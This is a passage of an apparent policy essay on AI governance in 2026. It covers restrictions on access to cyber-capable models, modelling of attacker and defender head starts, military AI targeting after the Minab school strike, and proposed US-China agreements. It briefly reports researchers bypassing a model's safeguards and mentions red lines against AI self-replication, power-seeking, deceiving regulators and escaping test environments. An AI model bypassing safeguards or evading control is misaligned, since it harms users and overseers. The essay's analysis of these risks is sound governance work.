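Accounts of the government's reasons differ. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government acted on a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. The Korea Times' *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (2026) cites a Semafor report that the government was concerned that a group linked to China had gained access to the model.

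If the order was a response to the Amazon report, it probably withheld little from attackers. Anthropic tested several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same flaws. The company had an interest in that result, but anyone with access to those models could repeat the test. Nationality was also a crude criterion, because a bypass works equally well for foreigners and Americans. An order based on nationality makes more sense against a known foreign group, although the group could try to hide its origin.

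Those cut off included many who posed no threat. A company that had built Fable 5 into its products could lose service even if all its staff were American. The South Korean organisations had received their credentials about ten days earlier and had not yet started using Mythos, Herald Business reported. The Korea Times saw the episode as an argument for AI sovereignty, a country's ability to rely on AI that no foreign government can switch off.

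The government restored American access first. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on 26 June it approved Mythos 5 for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the whole order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. But when the order ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its wider group of American and foreign partners.

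In return for its cooperation with the government, Anthropic got its models back, though the company did not describe any of its promises as formal conditions. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding work. It also made four commitments:

- to give designated US officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the models' safeguards
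- to tell the government quickly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research
- to work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

Some of the commitments extended testing that Anthropic and the US government had already done together for nearly two years. They let American officials see future models earlier but include nothing similar for allies. A foreign government could therefore regain use of a model and still learn about the next one later than Washington.

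ENISA gained access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September. On 10 September, an EU spokesman confirmed that the agency was testing the model and had already received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that selected partners had received Mythos 5 three months earlier. The newer version 5.1 was still closed, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). The EU's announced access was therefore limited to one agency testing a model that was no longer Anthropic's newest. Access came about a month after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, but the spokesman attributed it to "constructive engagement" with the company.

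### When withholding delays defenders more than attackers

The Bundesbank feared that attackers would obtain a model like Mythos before European banks did. Commey built a mathematical model of that danger. In it, a developer must decide whether to withhold an AI model that is useful for both attack and defence. Sophisticated attackers can look for a substitute by stealing the weights, distilling the model, buying access through intermediaries or using a comparable foreign release. Defenders can look for one too, but many lack the money, skills or legal right to use some of these routes.

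Suppose attackers find an adequate substitute at a rate of a per year, and defenders at a rate of d. The average waits are then 1/a and 1/d years. In Commey's main example, a is 0.95 and d is 0.70, so attackers wait 1.05 years on average and defenders 1.43. The chance that an attacker has a substitute after t years is

1 − e^(−at),

and the same formula with d gives the chance for a defender.

After one year, an attacker has a 61% chance of having a substitute and a defender has a 50% chance. Publishing the model at the start would have raised both to 100%, a gain of 39 percentage points for the attacker and 50 for the defender. If the model is equally useful to both, withholding it therefore hurts defenders more than attackers whenever a is larger than d.

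This result does not mean that the developer should publish, because amateur criminals have almost no other way to get the capability and would gain nearly the full 100 points. To find the best policy overall, Commey compares four by adding up their benefits and harms over time, with future years counting for less. A higher value is better.

| Policy | Value in the main example | Share of 2,048 sets of assumptions in which it is best |
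|---|---|---|
| Controlled access only | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Selected defenders first, then public release | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Immediate open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Immediate open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

In the main example, releasing to defenders first does slightly better than the other options, with public release following 1.72 years later. Commey warns against treating the 1.72 years as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year maximum the calculation allowed. Safeguards are worth including even though experts can remove them, since they still deter some casual misuse.

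The percentages in the table are the share of cases in which each policy wins when Commey varies 13 assumptions, not probabilities. They depend on how far each assumption may vary. Controlled access wins in 7.7% of cases when the ranges are narrow and in 32.3% when they are wide. The level of casual misuse matters especially. In the original ranges, controlled access wins in 2.5% of cases when misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range and in 38.2% when it is in the highest.

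A head start helps only if defenders finish protecting themselves before attackers find a substitute. If v is the yearly rate at which selected defenders turn access into working protection, and the developer sets no date for public release, their chance of being first is

v / (v + a).

With Commey's value of 2.5 for v, protection takes about five months on average, and the chance of being first is 72%. The same formula can be used for a defender who receives the model three months late, as ENISA did. For that defender to be first, attackers must also fail to find a substitute during those three months, which has a probability of e^(−0.95 × 0.25), or 79%. The defender's chance of being first therefore falls by 15 percentage points, to 57%, provided that it works as fast as the first group once it has access.

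A long head start may not help defenders if repairs are slow. If defenders take two years on average to make repairs and attackers need three months, defenders finish first at most 11% of the time, however long the developer delays public release.

Commey chose these rates to illustrate the argument, and nobody has measured the real ones. Commey also assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently, but a rival's open release may give both a substitute on the same day. Finally, Commey treats a substitute as either adequate or useless, though a cheap model might be good at finding flaws and bad at exploiting them.

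The model also needs to be changed to apply to states, because Commey's calculation includes harm to everyone, while a government may consider mainly harm to its own citizens. Such a government could prefer a restriction that leaves foreign defenders exposed, as long as the restriction also slows some attackers who threaten its own country. Foreign governments would have good reason to object.

### The case for giving some defenders a head start

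Anthropic expected in June that many other AI companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. If so, every defender would soon face attackers with such a model. Giving Mythos to a few organisations first lets them repair widely used software before that happens. Releasing it publicly straight away would start the attacks and the repairs at the same time.

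Partners can protect many people who don't have access. Anthropic said that by 2 June the first group had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws. It estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. Many of the new recipients maintain software that other organisations, including governments, depend on. A small hospital may gain more from a fix to its operating system than from access to a model it has no staff to run.

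More users would not necessarily mean faster repairs either. Anthropic says models can now find flaws in large numbers, so the main bottleneck is checking, reporting and fixing them. The few volunteers who maintain an open-source program could fall further behind if a thousand more organisations sent them reports. The Swiss regulator had a similar worry about banks.

Safeguards offer a compromise, but they also restrict defenders. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level cyber capabilities. A week later, it released Fable 5 to everyone, with classifiers that blocked even ambiguous requests such as finding vulnerabilities. Defenders could use the new model for ordinary coding but might have to do some of their security work elsewhere.

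These arguments support a temporary head start more strongly than they support Anthropic's choice of recipients. The company thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the best cyber tools, but after June's expansion it had chosen only about 200 organisations. Most of the first group were American. A restricted model can also leak, which shortens the head start without helping the defenders who are still waiting for access. The Next Web reported that unauthorised users reached Mythos through private channels soon after its launch.

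Developers also have commercial reasons to restrict access, since it protects their subscription revenue and keeps users dependent on them, even if it does not delay any attacker. Commey therefore recommends tying a head start to concrete results, such as how many patches the recipients have tested and which important systems they now protect. If developers published these results, excluded governments could judge whether their wait was making anyone safer.

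### When one government learns of a flaw first

A developer can also deploy a model internally, unseen by outsiders, and limit access to its partners. For example, an unreleased model might find a mathematical weakness in a widely used encryption method. The developer could tell its own government, then announce that a weakness exists without naming the method.

The developer's government could protect its own most vulnerable systems first, and could in principle use the weakness to spy on others. Governments and companies that were not briefed would know that some of their encryption might be weak, but not which part. Secrecy would still be strongly justified, because publishing the details would help attackers before most organisations could replace the affected encryption.

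Unlike the banks that wanted Mythos, these outsiders could protect themselves without the AI model, provided that sound replacement encryption was publicly available. But they could not reliably tell which systems to convert first. A bank with thousands of systems might spend months replacing encryption that was never at risk.

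## Judging the risks of asymmetric military use

A bank without the best AI model is easier to attack. So is an army facing an enemy with better AI, and if that enemy finds targets faster, the army's officers also have less time to check their own targets.

The danger depends on what the AI does. Decision-support software recommends targets or plans, and a person decides whether to act on them. An autonomous weapon selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross paper *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*. Nuclear command covers the warnings, advice and orders through which leaders decide whether to use nuclear weapons. AI could analyse radar warnings for nuclear command without having any power to launch. In practice, decision support can come close to autonomy if an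 officer approves every recommendation without reading it.

### How one side's speed shortens the other's review

Suppose state A has hidden missile launchers, and its officers take 30 minutes to check a target before firing. State B needs two hours on average to find and destroy a launcher, and is equally likely to succeed in any minute. The probability that a launcher survives until the review ends is then e^(−30/120), or 78%. If B adopts AI that cuts its average to 20 minutes, the probability falls to e^(−30/20), or 22%. To get back to 78%, A would have to cut its review to five minutes.

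State A could instead buy more launchers or hide them better, but that takes money and time, whereas a commander can shorten a review the same day. If A does shorten its review, State B faces an enemy that fires sooner and has a reason to cut its own checks.

Shorter reviews let more mistakes through. If 10 of 1,000 proposed targets are civilian sites, reviewers who catch nine of them allow one mistaken strike, while hurried reviewers who catch only three allow seven. Faster targeting can also increase the number of strikes. If the number of proposed targets doubled to 2,000 and the same share were civilian sites, the hurried reviewers would allow 14 mistaken strikes.

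Mistakes can widen a war because the side harmed by one may take it for a deliberate escalation. If its officers have only five minutes to respond, they may retaliate before anyone can explain the mistake, and they have less time to recognise a false alarm.

Such errors can happen without AI. O'Connor (2026) recalls in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the overwhelmed crew of an American warship, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. AI could make such errors rarer by doing routine work and leaving people more time for difficult cases. That depends on whether commanders use the time saved for checking or for more strikes.

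American commanders have emphasised speed. In March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said AI helped leaders make smarter decisions "faster than the enemy can react" (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). If an enemy believes this claim, it has a reason to speed up its own decisions.

A state might also attack first because it feared losing its nuclear deterrent, the danger that Katzke and Futerman saw in a race to superintelligence. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that even very advanced AI could not make a disarming strike reliable. The attacker could never test such a strike realistically, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its systems from networks. This argument would reassure a government worried about its deterrent only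 if that government believed it.

### Maven in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Within 24 hours, they had struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, decision-support software made by the American company Palantir. According to a White House count cited by Klare, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days.

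The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage for militants' hideouts. The current system combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. Before Maven, commanders had to consult eight or nine separate systems. An officer can now select a target on the screen, and the software suggests which unit should attack it, by what route and with which weapons.

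In late 2024, the developers added Anthropic's Claude, which can summarise documents and help produce ranked lists of targets. After a strike, the combined system can read damage reports and draw up a new list within minutes.

Maven's speed is little evidence of its accuracy. According to Pentagon figures published in 2024 and cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. The system may have improved since then, and recognising a truck is a different task from judging whether to attack it.

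It is also unclear how much the speed helped the United States. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that US forces had mostly run out of designated targets, but in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. Steven Feldstein, a former US official quoted by O'Connor, thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. If he is right, a rival that copies Maven's pace would give up careful review for a smaller advantage than it expects.

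### What caused the strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor reports 156 civilian deaths, 120 of them children. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers among the dead, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

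Most accounts blame an old database entry. The school and a Revolutionary Guard base had once shared a compound, but satellite images show that by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that an outdoor play area has been visible on Google Earth since 2017. Central Command nevertheless set the target coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to two sources cited in KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.

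People familiar with the campaign disagree about whether AI contributed. The sources in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) blame the people who compile target lists years in advance. They think the compound was probably on such a list, and that AI might have prevented the strike by comparing satellite images or finding the school online. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026). But US officials cited in other press reports listed over-reliance on AI among the causes. Klare describes a preliminary assessment that the school had been added to an AI-generated list without enough human supervision, but still considers AI's role unclear.

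Haste may have mattered even if AI did not choose the target. According to The New Arab, three sources told CNN that the targeting platform contained repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that senior commanders ignored them for "expediency". A separate surveillance tool had detected the changes at the site, but its findings never reached the database.

If these accounts are right, Minab is evidence that a fast campaign can weaken review. The Americans had chosen when to attack, and Iran had no comparable advantage in targeting, so Minab is not evidence that a rival's AI forced them to hurry.

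In September, experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that they found "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks. The White House and State Department rejected the report. The finding about the point of impact does not rule out a database error, because planners with an old record could have aimed at the school believing it was a military building.

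The Pentagon had still not released its own findings by 26 November, though lawmakers had demanded them in July (Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026)). Members of Congress say the investigating officer submitted a first version in April and Central Command has held it since, according to Egypt Independent. Central Command's chief said on 19 May that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026)). The findings would settle AI's role only if they showed whether Maven proposed or ranked the school, who saw the warnings, and how long anyone spent checking the target.

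### When a supplier refuses

Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Klare reports that the government barred Anthropic from providing services to the military.

Courts have reached different conclusions about two designations of Anthropic made under different laws. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 13 October,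 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

The government has a practical concern, since an army that depends on a model could be in trouble if the developer changed or withdrew it during a war. But a developer may know better than its customer where a model is unreliable, and a government that punishes refusals will hear fewer warnings.

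Anthropic's refusal did not stop the military from using AI, because other companies could take Anthropic's place. The Pentagon recruited OpenAI, among others. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the administration acknowledged using xAI's technology to enable strikes on Iran. A company that refuses may therefore lose the contract without making the war any safer, unless its rivals set the same conditions.

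Those conditions would not have ruled out the use of Maven at Minab, where the software supported human decisions and the targets were foreign. A supplier would also find them hard to enforce. In June, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the school strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*).

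### What governments have agreed

The narrowest agreement covers nuclear weapons. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The statement does not restrict AI in early-warning systems, so it would still be consistent with the statement for a president to order a launch because AI had mistaken a flock of birds for missiles.

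President Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Bessent described it in a television interview the next day, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions:

- humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions"
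- no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved

The first version could require a person to approve every strike. The third would require a person only to start the campaign, as Trump did in Iran, after which software could choose all 13,000 targets. A ban on autonomy in "major military actions" falls somewhere between the two, depending on what counts as major.

A Chinese text could show which version Xi accepted, but AsiaOne's report quotes only the American side. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. Until Beijing publishes matching language, as it did in 2024, the safest reading is that both leaders support some human involvement but have not publicly agreed on how much.

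More than 50 states have endorsed the US-led 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. They promise to test their systems, train the people who use them, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. The declaration is voluntary, and neither China nor Russia has joined. Its first version, in February 2023, also called for human control in nuclear decisions, but the United States dropped that passage from the final text in November.

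The REAIM meetings, on responsible AI in the military domain, have lost the support of the United States and China. Both countries endorsed a general call to action at the first meeting, which the Netherlands and South Korea convened in The Hague in February 2023. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed a more detailed blueprint but China did not. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration at the third meeting, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, but neither the United States nor China did.

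### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Only the UN talks in Geneva might lead to a binding treaty. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. At the review conference in November 2026, Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries led a push for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

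The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers AI weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was cut back during the final night. At about 2:00 on 21 November, delegates were considering a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

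An expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. This is a small advance on the group's previous task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Because the consensus rule remains, the United States or Russia can still block the final text.

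Even a strong treaty might not cover systems like Maven. If it covered only weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, an army could avoid it by having an officer approve each strike, even after only a brief review.

### What "a human involved" would take

A single officer who approved 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have 86 seconds for each. Many people share the work, so this is not how long anyone spent on the targets in Iran. The people Albergotti interviewed say that reviewers normally recheck planned targets during the 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

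If N reviewers each work h hours, and each of T targets gets k separate reviews, the time for one review in minutes is

60 × N × h / (k × T).

For 1,000 targets and 12-hour shifts, the formula gives:

| Reviewers | One review per target | Two reviews per target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 seconds | 22 seconds |
| 10 | 7 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 50 | 36 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 100 | 72 minutes | 36 minutes |

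Suppose a proper check takes 30 minutes and each target needs two such checks. The first day's 1,000 targets would require 84 reviewers. At the average pace of the first 38 days, about 342 targets a day, 29 reviewers would be enough. These numbers are small for a military with thousands of people working on intelligence and target lists. A shortage of reviewers is therefore a weak justification for approving a strike on a fixed building in seconds. A mobile launcher, however, may leave before a half-hour check ends. Commanders with the authority to approve strikes are scarcer than analysts and could still become a bottleneck.

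More time helps only if reviewers have new information to check. Two reviewers who each miss 30% of civilian sites will together miss 9% if their mistakes are independent. If both rely on the same outdated database entry, the second may miss everything the first did. At Minab, a recent satellite image or an internet search would probably have been more useful than another half-hour with the database. A rule on human involvement would therefore need to require at least one check against a source outside the targeting system, and to let the reviewer stop the strike if that source contradicts the system's data.

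A military could test its reviewers by hiding known civilian sites among the targets in an exercise and counting how many the reviewers catch at different speeds. If they caught nearly all the sites at 300 targets a day but only half at 1,000, commanders would know they need more reviewers or fewer strikes. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser quoted by O'Connor, wants militaries to check the results of real strikes as well, because otherwise they cannot tell whether AI is making their decisions better or worse.

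## Choosing what an agreement should limit

A rule that a person must check each military target restricts one use of AI but does not limit the rest of the race. Governments could agree to less, such as only comparing how they test models, or to far more, such as stopping the development of more capable AI. A state may race because it doubts that its rival is holding back, because it wants to release a model first, or because it wants to build one first. An agreement can remove one of these reasons without weakening the others.

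### Exchanging test methods

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), an article for the Brookings Institution think tank, proposes a very modest arrangement in which American and Chinese technical experts would meet regularly. They would compare how they test models for dangers such as cyberattacks, help with making weapons of mass destruction, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. They would also share ways to reduce these risks.

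MacCarthy and Schonander model their proposal on the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. Each government wanted to keep humans in control for its own reasons, so the two negotiated only when and how to announce that position. Under the proposal, neither government would promise anything in return for a promise by the other. Red lines and limits on release would have to wait until the two sides had rebuilt some trust.

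*Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, also calls for narrow talks on testing, with limits on what each side shares. The two countries could discuss how to organise a red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave, but not how they prompt models to disclose sensitive data. Singer opposes easing chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, and considers a grand bargain to end the competition unrealistic and undesirable.

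Neither side gives up much in an exchange of this kind. The leader probably teaches more than it learns, because it has tested more capable models. The main benefit is that each government finds out how seriously the other takes the danger, which is a condition for restraint in the RAND model. But the exchange doesn't make winning less attractive, so two governments could keep racing even if they compared tests every month.

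MacCarthy and Schonander reply that governments cannot yet do more, and a survey by Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, partly supports them. For GovAI, an AI governance institute, Kimmel asked 13 experts to rate 12 topics for talks between the US and Chinese governments, both for feasibility and for value in reducing serious risks. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China, and six were involved in unofficial talks on AI safety. Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials thought productive talks were more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and using new models to repair open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about nearly every topic.

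When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, the leading topics included AI that helps people make biological or chemical weapons, and the risks from terrorists and other non-state actors. Both governments fear these threats, so neither gives up an advantage over the other by cooperating against them. That makes the topics easier to discuss, but for the same reason an agreement on them would do little to slow the race. The sample of experts was small, and Kimmel found them through personal contacts and referrals.

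### Warning each other of incidents

Governments could also promise to tell each other when something goes wrong. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, proposed a version of this in Venice. Its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls for national authorities that register models, report incidents and prepare contingency plans together. They would also agree on tripwires, warning signs that trigger a response chosen in advance. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for more openness about "serious incidents and near misses", according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

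The leader gives up more by reporting accidents, because new kinds of accident tend to happen first with the most capable models. A full account of July's attack on Hugging Face, for example, would have revealed an unreleased OpenAI research model to China. The follower learns about faults that its own models may develop a few months later. In return, the leader gets a better chance of explaining an accident before a rival mistakes it for an attack.

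A tripwire affects the race more than a warning does. If both governments had agreed to suspend similar training whenever a model escaped its test environment, a developer could stop after an escape without losing ground to its rival. With only a warning, the rival could use the pause to catch up.

### Drawing shared red lines

A red line is a ban on something that AI may never do, or that people may never use it for. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), agreed in Beijing, proposes five. No AI system should:

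- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other lines

In September 2025, two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which urged governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026. Its signatories include 15 Nobel Prize and Turing Award winners, OpenAI's chief scientist and the Chinese developer Z.ai. The campaign gives examples of possible red lines, such as bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons and on building systems that nobody can shut down, but doesn't endorse particular ones.

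How much a red line restricts developers depends on its wording. The Beijing statement bans AI that is *able* to carry out serious cyberattacks, so a developer could not keep such a model even in its own laboratory. One of the campaign's examples bans only the "uncontrolled release" of such systems, so a developer could still use one internally or give it to selected partners. The Beijing wording might force OpenAI to give up the model it rated "Critical" for cybersecurity in September, while the campaign's wording would restrict only how the company released it.

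The Beijing line on self-improvement is weaker than it looks, because it allows an AI system to build a more capable successor as long as people approve and help. Companies could therefore continue the recursive self-improvement that worries Amodei, provided their staff approved each step.

Vague terms can also make an agreement fail. Kimmel recalls that in 2015 China and the United States promised not to steal trade secrets online "with the intent" of helping their companies. The promise soon failed because neither government trusted the other to judge intent. A ban on AI that gains power "unduly" could fail in the same way.

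Supporters reply that rivals can at least agree on red lines, since no government wants a disaster that crosses borders. They point out that the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975, during the Cold War. The convention also shows the danger of a ban without inspections, because the Soviet Union joined it and then ran a large secret weapons programme.

The campaign will almost certainly miss its deadline. In September, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would not take part in a "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that a UN committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance on 25 November by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The United States and the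 EU objected, although the draft would affirm the UN's role in hosting discussions of civilian AI. Guterres now wants governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year.

### Setting conditions before release

Governments could require developers to prove that a model is safe before they release it, instead of banning a capability outright. The IDAIS Venice statement describes how this might work. Governments would agree on early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model might be close to crossing a red line. A developer would do only limited testing on a model below these thresholds, but would have to submit a safety case for one above them. Governments could require independent experts to approve the safety case before any further training or deployment. Countries could enforce the rules by closing their markets to developers from places that ignored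 them.

A shared condition removes much of the reward for releasing first, because no developer can win customers by skipping a test that its rivals must pass. The leader loses some months of revenue. The follower also loses revenue, and if it publishes open weights it may lose its business model, because reviewers would have reason to ask for stronger proof of safety when nobody can recall the weights. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that China would see pressure on open models as a backdoor way to restrain its competitiveness.

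If an agreement sets conditions only on release, developers can keep using dangerous models internally, where rivals cannot see them. An earlier IDAIS statement addressed this by asking developers of the most advanced models to satisfy regulators during training as well as before deployment, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*.

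Even a model that works exactly as intended could threaten a rival. Suppose one government has strong evidence that another will be able to deploy an enormously powerful AI system within two years. It could accept this, or try to prevent it with sanctions or sabotage, which might start a war. It could also negotiate before deployment, but it would want an agreement on what the system is for as well as a test of its safety.

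States would easily agree on uses such as medical research and clean energy. Physics research would be harder to agree on because it might lead to new weapons. Even preventing global catastrophes could be controversial if it meant monitoring people in other countries. The state with the AI system would also have to convince its rival that it would keep to the agreed uses once it had the power to ignore them.

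### Limiting training

A limit on training applies before a dangerous model exists, so it can remove the reward for building one first as well as for releasing one first. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "compute pause button" that would block training runs above a set amount of compute. Governments could do this by restricting who gets AI chips, or by requiring authorisation before anyone uses a large cluster of them.

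*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence. The treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and further training of existing models above 10²³, and would require approval and monitoring of any run above 10²². Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility.

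The limit on unmonitored clusters would make forbidden training slow, but some training that ought to be monitored could still escape notice. A legal, unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s running at half their peak speed would take about 15 days to reach 10²² operations, the threshold for monitoring. It would take four years to reach 10²⁴, the threshold above which the treaty forbids training.

That protection weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking took about four times as much compute as the proposed limit allows. At that rate of improvement, a developer could train an equally capable model within the limit after about 15 months. After three years, governments would have to monitor individual chips to get the protection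 they once got from monitoring clusters of 16.

A treaty could instead limit capability and raise the limit over time, as the AI Futures Project proposed in July 2026 in a scenario called "Plan A". According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, the United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down the existing ones, of which the group thinks they could find 98.5%. The two countries would move these chips to data centres that both could audit. Companies would continue to train and sell models there, but only up to a common capability limit, which both governments would raise at the same time and rate.

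AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the two countries pause in the mid-2030s at AI about as capable as the best human experts, and use it to work out how to make superintelligence safe. It says this would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, but doesn't predict that the countries will follow the plan.

The leader would give up its lead, because a common ceiling lets the follower catch up. Astral Codex Ten argues that China might agree for this reason, since it is losing the race and an "enforced tie" would suit it. Kimmel doubts that China would see it that way and thinks it may regard such a deal as a covert attempt to contain its rise. He notes that China appears to be building towards nuclear parity instead of negotiating limits while it is behind. With a tie in AI, China would no longer be behind, but it would still have to admit foreign auditors to its data centres.

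Another criticism, made in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, is that Plan A has plenty of detail on making compute visible but no real procedures for how the two governments would make decisions. This could matter as soon as one government wanted to raise the ceiling and the other thought it unsafe. MIRI's draft, by contrast, requires the United States and China to both agree to any lasting change, so the existing limits stay in force if they disagree. A technical director could tighten or loosen some limits in an emergency, but for only 30 days without their approval.

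Even good rules depend on the people who apply them. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* observes that in the AI Futures Project's own disaster scenarios, the monitoring works but officials approve weak safety cases or explain away the alarms. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that an American president could reorganise the industry as quickly as the plan requires. He adds that the plan ignores how AI could concentrate power inside the Chinese state. Limiting the gap between two countries does not limit either government's power over its own people.

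### Building one laboratory together

Rival states would have much less reason to race if they built advanced AI together. The usual model is CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund and govern jointly. Governments would pool their money, chips and researchers in one project. They would have less need to inspect each other's laboratories, because their own scientists would work in the shared one.

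The leader would give up the most, since it would share its best methods with a rival and lose sole control of the results. The follower would give up an independent programme but immediately reach the frontier. CERN's members face an easier choice, because particle physics brings little commercial or military advantage to the country that makes a discovery first.

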